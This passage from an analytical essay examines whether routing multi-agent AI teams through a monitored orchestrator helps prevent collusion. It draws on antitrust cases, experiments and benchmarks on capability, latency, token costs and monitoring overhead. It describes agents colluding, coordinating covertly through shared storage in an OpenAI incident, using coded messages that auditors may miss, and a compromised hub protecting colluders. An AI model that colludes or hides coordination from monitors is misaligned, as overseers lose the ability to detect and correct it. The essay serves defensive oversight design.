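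A program can also coordinate competitors if its owner writes the rules that way. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, lists hub-and-spoke arrangements as one of four ways in which AI agents might restrict competition. It cites the Eturas case, in which travel agents shared booking software that capped the discounts they could offer. In 2016, the European Union's Court of Justice held that the travel agents could be liable if they knew about the cap and hadn't publicly distanced themselves from it. The software applied the same limit to everyone, so no one had to carry promises between them. A developer can find a rule like this by reading the program's code, but nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights what it will do as an orchestrator.

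An orchestrator has most of the powers that Toys "R" Us used. It decides what each agent works on and learns about the others, and it can reassign a disobedient agent's work. The experiments with dishonest or biased agents at the center of a star network, and Colosseum's hospital coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies, suggest that an agent in such a position can do unusual damage. The researchers chose which agents would misbehave, so these results show how harmful a compromised hub can be, but not how often an orchestrator would become compromised.

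Using a copy of the outer agents as the orchestrator could make the problem in Tirole's model worse. The contractor has to bribe the supervisor because they want different things. If the agents share an aim that their overseer would reject, a copy may share it too and protect them for free. If the supervisor puts a value $V$ on the scheme's success, the reward has to satisfy

$$r \ge kG + V.$$

With $G = 40$, $k = 0.5$ and $V = 30$, the required reward rises from 20 to 50, which is more than the proof saves. The reward must also be something the orchestrator cares about, and developers may not know what that is.

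However, two copies of a model don't necessarily have the same aims. In one Colosseum test, a monitor exposed colluders that ran on the same model as the monitor, so different instructions were enough to make copies work against each other. This is encouraging when a bad instruction reaches only some of the agents, but we can infer much less from it about an aim that every copy acquired in training.

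A loyal copy can also be a poor judge. Wijk and colleagues found that their GPT-5.6 Sol assistants adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a human equivalent called cognitive capture, in which regulators who spend years with an industry come to share its assumptions. Both problems can occur without a bribe or any intention to deceive.

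A developer can split the hub's jobs among several systems. An orchestrator could plan the work while a simple program carried the messages and kept a log that the orchestrator couldn't edit. A monitor running on a different model could then read the log. Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar separation among people, so that the team that tunes agents for performance doesn't also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Splitting the hub's jobs would make a dishonest orchestrator easier to catch, but the overseer would still depend on the monitor to recognize what the orchestrator was doing.

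### Remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues sort human defenses against collusion into sanctions, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring and audits, changes to market rules, and governance. They propose an AI version of each. They describe their analysis as mainly conceptual, and the evidence for these proposals is uneven.

Sanctions have the best experimental support. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues, in which simple learning algorithms set prices and lost points for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. Sanctions also had a large effect on language models in market experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. But both studies penalized the competing firms, and neither tested whether a penalty would stop a hub from organizing collusion.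 A penalized agent can also return under a new name, since a developer can easily copy or slightly modify a model.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing different models, as Drexler did. They cite Keppo and colleagues, who found that more varied algorithms reduced collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues saw no such benefit, so diversity may help in some markets but not others.

#### Rotation

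Governments rotate regulators between posts so that they don't become too close to the companies they oversee. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating agents' partners, model versions and overseers in the same way. Toys "R" Us took more than a year and a half to negotiate its agreements, and an orchestrator that the developer replaced every day would have trouble running a scheme like that.

The replacement hub would have to differ from the old one, though, because a fresh copy of the same model has the same tendencies and could pick up the scheme from notes its predecessor left behind. The closest experimental support for rotation comes from the games in which Dineen and colleagues cleared the receiver's memory. That support is only indirect, because the receiver was one of the communicating agents and not a hub.

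#### Random audits

If agents can predict when someone will check their work, they can behave well just for those checks. Idowu and colleagues therefore want some audits to be random. An auditor could reconstruct everything the agents did, or replay a run with some of the messages removed to see whether the coordination continues.

A small number of audits can catch a long scheme. If an overseer audits 5% of runs at random, a scheme that continues for 50 runs has a 92% chance of facing at least one audit:

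$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

A scheme that needs only one run has a 5% chance of being caught. These figures also assume that the auditor recognizes any collusion it sees, and the experiments on coded messages give reason to doubt that. Idowu and colleagues support random audits mainly by argument and report no measured effect on language-model agents.

#### Rewards for reporting

Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel for which the European Commission fined other truck makers a total of €2.93 billion. A hub can respond to the same incentive, as Hasbro did when it applied for leniency in the British toy case.

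For AI, Idowu and colleagues propose immunity for the first agent that breaks with a scheme and hands over its logs, as well as agents whose only job is to find collusion. They also discuss Banerjee's (2023) design for pricing algorithms, in which the regulator promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then wants to be the first to cut, prices return to the competitive level, and the regulator never has to pay. Banerjee's rule is a mathematical proposal, so it doesn't show how language models would respond.

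Agents could abuse a reward for reporting collusion by accusing innocent teammates, or by taking turns colluding and confessing. Idowu and colleagues also point out that an agent may have learned to collude without representing its behavior as collusion, so it would have nothing to confess. An independent log would help an overseer check accusations, for the same reason that Tirole's principal needs proof.

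In a strict star, an agent can report the hub only through the hub itself. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication can weaken reporting schemes in general. A developer could avoid this by giving every agent a one-way line to the overseer that the hub can't read or block. That line might not have changed much in the OpenAI incident, where very few agents considered reporting.

#### Limits on what the hub may pass on

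The Commission's order against Toys "R" Us left the company in the middle of the market as the makers' largest customer. It barred the company from telling one supplier about another's complaints, plans or intentions regarding sales to discounters, and from asking suppliers for information about those sales. The company complained that this was a gag order that would interfere with the normal flow of information. Wood replied that the retailer had no good reason to see its suppliers' records of shipments to its competitors, and could still make sure it received what the suppliers had promised.

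A developer could similarly allow an orchestrator, for example, to assign tasks and deliver finished work but not to tell one agent what another had agreed to do. A simple program could enforce this if the orchestrator had to choose from fixed message types, but free text would again require a monitor to judge what each message meant. The restriction is easier to justify for toy makers, who are supposed to compete, than for agents on one team, who may need to know each other's plans to do the job.

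## What a star topology costs in capability, time and money

Sending messages between outer agents through a monitored hub adds a step to each one and makes the agents wait for the hub. Inspecting the traffic takes computing power. Restricting or rewriting messages leaves the agents with less information from one another.

Routing messages through a hub and monitoring them are separate burdens, and a developer can take on one without the other. For example, agents in Anthropic's coding teams message each other directly, and according to Anthropic, each agent's mailbox is a file on the user's computer. A monitor could read those files without a hub if it copied them before the software deleted them at the end of the session. A star with an unmonitored hub adds delay without adding oversight.

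### Nine reports of 20,000 tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose nine agents each return a 20,000-token report after a round of work. The orchestrator then has to read 180,000 tokens or discard some of them.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, or working memory. Willison's *Subagents* puts the usual upper limit at about 1,000,000 tokens but notes that benchmarks often find better results below 200,000. One round of reports would take up 180,000 tokens, leaving the orchestrator only 20,000 below that level for its instructions, plan and replies. A second round would bring the total to 360,000, and a sixth would exceed the upper limit. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues, from experience with one coding incident, that every token in the orchestrator's context also competes for its attention.

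The total amount of reading depends on what the hub passes on. In the last row below, the hub condenses each report to 2,000 tokens and sends all nine agents the same 18,000-token digest.

| Arrangement | Read at the hub | Read by each outer agent | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Complete topology, all reports shared | None | 160,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Star that relays every report | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,620,000 |
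| Star that sends a digest | 180,000 | 18,000 | 342,000 |

At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens read, sharing everything costs $4.32 and the digest costs $1.03. The star is cheaper only because the hub discards 90% of each report. If the hub relayed everything, the star would cost more than the complete topology. A simple program could relay the reports without a model, and a monitor would then have to read the 180,000 tokens in the second row.

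An orchestrator can also become a queue. Suppose it needs $s$ seconds to deal with each message and is busy for a share $u$ of the time. If messages arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of

$$W = \frac{u\,s}{2(1-u)}.$$

If the orchestrator takes 30 seconds to handle each message and each outer agent sends one every five minutes, six outer agents keep it busy 60% of the time, and a message waits an average of 22.5 seconds. With nine agents, it is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 135 seconds. With ten, the queue keeps growing. Most of this delay comes from having a language model at the center, since a program that only relays messages would handle each one in a fraction of a second.

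### Teams with and without a hub

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much these problems matter in practice. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of job, in five arrangements:

- **One agent** did the whole job.
- **Isolated agents** worked on it separately, and a collector joined their answers without comparing them.
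- **A complete topology** let three agents debate for three rounds and agree on an answer.
- **A star** had an orchestrator that divided the work among three agents and checked their results.
- **A hybrid** added some direct messages between the outer agents of the star.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed. The enlarged version of the study also covers command-line tasks. The star completed 28% of these, a single agent 34%, and isolated agents 35%.

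| Job | One agent | Isolated agents | Complete | Star |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Averaged over these five jobs, the star completed 47% of tasks and the complete topology 49%. The gap is small and uncertain. The software test used only 20 tasks, so each model's score in each arrangement could be off by about 20 points. The star also had an extra agent and a different way of reaching decisions, so the links alone may not explain the gap. Colosseum's teams also did somewhat better in a complete topology.

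The type of task mattered much more. The star scored 28 points higher than a single agent on financial analysis and 29 points lower on Minecraft. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

The steps in a Minecraft task usually had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The star's orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Only the third agent was necessary, because the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory.

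Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but it isn't a strict rule. In the office tasks, a single agent completed 63%, and the complete topology still improved on that. If this pattern holds for stronger models, developers will need teams for fewer of today's jobs. Using one agent where it performs as well as a team also avoids the risk of collusion within the team.

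A developer who removed the direct links from the hybrid teams, which added direct messages to the star, would not have measurably reduced their average success. The hybrid averaged 45.2% and the plain star 46.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The hybrid also took 60% more turns, an average of 44.3 compared with 27.7. Direct messages did seem to help in Minecraft, where the hybrid completed 35% of tasks and the star 28%.

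Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research. The star averaged 47%, the complete topology 46% and a single agent 38%. The complete topology no longer had its earlier advantage on this task, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

A developer might run the hub on a different model from the other agents so that it doesn't share their faults, but this may lower performance more than centralizing does. In five web-research tests that mixed OpenAI or Google models of different strengths, or combined the two companies' models, stars scored 13 to 20 points below the same arrangement running entirely on the stronger model. The study gives conflicting baselines for two mixtures of Anthropic models, so their effect is unclear. These results don't apply to a simple relay program, or to a separate monitor that doesn't plan the work.

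### Fewer omissions, but not a fourfold drop in failures

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with isolated agents, 7.8 in the complete topology, 5.1 in the hybrid and 4.4 in the star. These figures, which are based on the tokens in the agents' records, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed.

The success rates give much smaller differences. Let $E$ be the share of tasks that fail. One agent failed 53.4% of the time, isolated agents 63.0% and the star 53.7%, so

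$$\frac{E_{\text{isolated}}}{E_{\text{one}}} = \frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18, \qquad \frac{E_{\text{star}}}{E_{\text{one}}} = \frac{0.537}{0.534} \approx 1.01.$$

The larger figures also didn't help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

A hub that checks work seems to catch some kinds of mistakes. Agents left out a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases in the star, 11.2% in the complete topology and 24.1% when isolated. The rates for contradictions were 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8% respectively. The star and the complete topology did equally well on accumulated numerical errors. The orchestrator can therefore recover some of the information a team loses by dividing its work, at least when it has only three agents' results to read.

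### Whether the teams had equal computing power

A team may do better than one agent simply because it does more work. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems' reasoning budgets, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, and gave them all the same tools.

The systems don't appear to have used equal amounts of computation. The star and the single agent succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which implies that the star used about three times as many tokens. The published settings also allow the single agent 10 steps, the three debating agents 27 in total, and the star's three outer agents 45 in total, plus the orchestrator's own steps. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that they matched the maximum number of steps. Extra computation could explain part of the star's advantage on financial analysis, but not the losses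 in Minecraft.

The comparison between the star and the complete topology is less sensitive to this problem. The star took 27.7 turns on average, 6% more than the complete topology's 26.1. The single agent took 7.2, so most of the star's extra turns came from using a team rather than from adding a hub.

That may change with larger teams. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and the star's gains with Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five. Their curve, fitted to all the arrangements combined, predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

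### Counting links doesn't predict the bill

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, also found that a star and a denser mesh, in which agents communicated directly, had similar task scores. The agents had different expertise and wrote research proposals together. The benchmark also tested a chain and a tree with several levels of planners. The tree had the worst scores and used many tokens.

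The mesh used the fewest tokens, although it had more links than the star. The researchers rescaled token use so that the lowest value was 0 and the highest 100, which hides the actual size of the savings. They also let token use vary between the topologies, tested small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and had a language model score the proposals, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

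*CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents route messages, tested newer models in groups of 25 agents. It counted the tokens agents read in a star, a chain, a ring and a bipartite network, in which agents form two sets and link only to agents in the other set. These are the averages per run for four of the ten models when agents had to use a messaging tool.

| Model | Chain | Ring | Bipartite | Star |
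| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.66 million | 1.95 million | 0.31 million | 0.23 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.95 million | 6.28 million | 0.76 million | 0.68 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.3 million | 5.28 million | 0.67 million | 0.61 million |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 0.78 million | 0.95 million | 0.75 million | 0.50 million |

With all ten models, the chain used more tokens than the star, from 1.6 to 61 times as many. A message may need 24 steps to cross a chain of 25 agents but at most two in a star, and each agent along the way rereads the conversation so far. Some runs also looped until they reached a limit of 2,048 transmissions, which inflated the averages. A chain has as many links as a star, so the star uses fewer tokens because its paths are shorter.

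*Codebook Agent* (2026) also reports that the usual way of estimating token use from a network's structure ranked topologies in the opposite order to their measured use. Developers therefore have to run a star and count the tokens to know what it will cost.

Very dense communication can still use a lot of tokens. *GoAgent* (2026) found that complete networks and debates used excessive tokens. It organized agents into groups and removed unnecessary links between them, which reduced token use by 17% compared with the best existing method. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trained agents to choose how to communicate on each problem. On a test of general knowledge, these agents used 112,000 tokens, compared with 97,000 for a single agent and between 471,000 and 2.71 million for other teams.

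These savings come from adapting communication to the job, which is harder to combine with fixed oversight. If agents choose their own links, the overseer gives up some control over who can talk to whom. A relay program could let agents choose their recipients and still send every message through one monitored point, but each message would then take the extra step through the relay.

### How developers arrange their products

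Developers already use stars for reasons that have little to do with collusion. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates subagents to pursue different parts of it. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own context, and return condensed findings. Anthropic recommends such teams for valuable jobs that have many parallel parts or involve more information than one context can hold. It considers them a poor fit when agents need to share the same context or depend heavily on each other, and says most coding has fewer parallel parts than research.

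In June 2025 figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that its team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal research test. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. The comparison did not hold computing power equal, and Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing. A single agent with a much larger token budget might have closed some of the gap.

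*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports a wider range from the company's later guidance, with teams of agents typically using three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent jobs. The extra tokens go toward giving several agents the same background, exchanging messages, and summarizing results.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator and subagents, because this design handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. It also acknowledges the drawbacks. If a subagent checking security finds a login flaw that matters to another subagent reviewing the software's design, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Important details often disappear after several such handoffs, and the whole system stops if the orchestrator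 fails.

For work in which agents build on each other's findings, Anthropic suggests a shared store that all of them can read and write. Discoveries then reach every agent immediately, and the others can continue if one stops. These performance benefits conflict directly with safety, because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents organized themselves through the same kind of shared storage. Developers who provide such a store on purpose can at least monitor it from the start.

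Anthropic's teams of coding agents serve a similar need. The company recommends them for jobs such as investigating a fault, where agents can test competing explanations and challenge each other's conclusions. It warns that teams use significantly more tokens, and that one agent or a set of subagents works better for sequential jobs or edits to the same file. The feature is still experimental and off by default.

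A lead agent may not review its team's work. When a member of a coding team has to plan before making changes, it sends its plan to the lead, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reading it. The member's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. A developer who wants the lead to oversee the work would have to add a review step and accept the delay.

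Anthropic also offers workflows in which a script replaces the orchestrator, so ordinary code determines each next step. The script can't join a scheme for reasons of its own, but it is less able to change the plan when an agent finds something unexpected. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent information and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

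All this advice comes from one company and concerns its own products, so it may not represent the industry. But it suggests that many developers would lose little by using a star, because they would choose one anyway. A star mainly hurts jobs that need discussion between agents.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest public figure for the overhead of monitoring, "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If running a group of agents costs $1,000 in computing power, monitoring them would add about $200.

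OpenAI keeps the cost down by checking in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. Those systems examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If the classifiers cost a share $a$ of the monitored computing power, and investigating a share $p$ of the activity costs $b$ times as much as that activity did, the overhead is

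$$a + pb.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 2%, $p$ is 6% and $b$ is 3, which makes the overhead 20%. If false alarms double $p$, the share that needs investigation, the overhead rises to 38%. A monitor that raises many false alarms therefore costs more to run, and it also wastes people's time.

The 20% figure is an estimate, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and testing. A spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of all inference, the monitoring would add about 10% to total inference compute.

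The figure doesn't measure the cost of a hub, because OpenAI's system monitors each agent's reasoning and actions, whereas a monitor at a hub might read only the messages. If each of the nine agents in the earlier example processed 200,000 tokens to produce its 20,000-token report, a monitor that read only the reports would read a tenth as much. But it would miss anything the agents did outside the message system, such as leaving notes in a package service.

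Closing those other routes also takes time and money. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the environments and expanded monitoring. In August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. These delays followed a serious incident, so a developer who builds in the same protections from the start might lose less time and money.

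### What restricting and rewriting cost

Blocking has more evidence than any other form of restriction, because Kim and colleagues tested isolated agents, which resemble a star whose hub collects results but passes nothing between agents. Across the five jobs in the table, the isolated agents completed 39% of tasks, compared with 47% for the star with an orchestrator. On web research with the three newer models, the isolated agents completed 37% and the star completed 47%.

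These gaps probably overstate how much blocking hurts performance. The collector didn't compare the agents' answers or correct mistakes, so the isolated teams lost the orchestrator's checking as well as each other's information. A blocking hub could still check answers before combining them. The effect also depends on the task, and the isolated agents did better than the star on command-line tasks.

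The drawbacks of rewriting are much less clear. Paraphrasing can weaken a hidden code, but none of these benchmarks compares the same team with and without a paraphraser. To paraphrase the nine reports, a model would have to read 180,000 tokens and write about as many. At 100 tokens a second, rewriting each report would take more than three minutes, although several copies of the model could work in parallel.

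The effect on quality is harder to estimate. Suppose each rewrite preserves 90% of the details that a later agent needs. After five rewrites, only 59% remain:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The low rate of omissions in the star shows that this kind of loss need not be the main problem in a team of three with short reports, but it is weak evidence about nine agents with reports of 20,000 tokens each. A researcher could test the larger case by running the same team on the same jobs with a hub that relays every message word for word, paraphrases it, or shortens it to a tenth of its length. If each version had the same total computing budget, the differences in success would show how much rewriting reduces success, separately from the effects of centralizing and monitoring.
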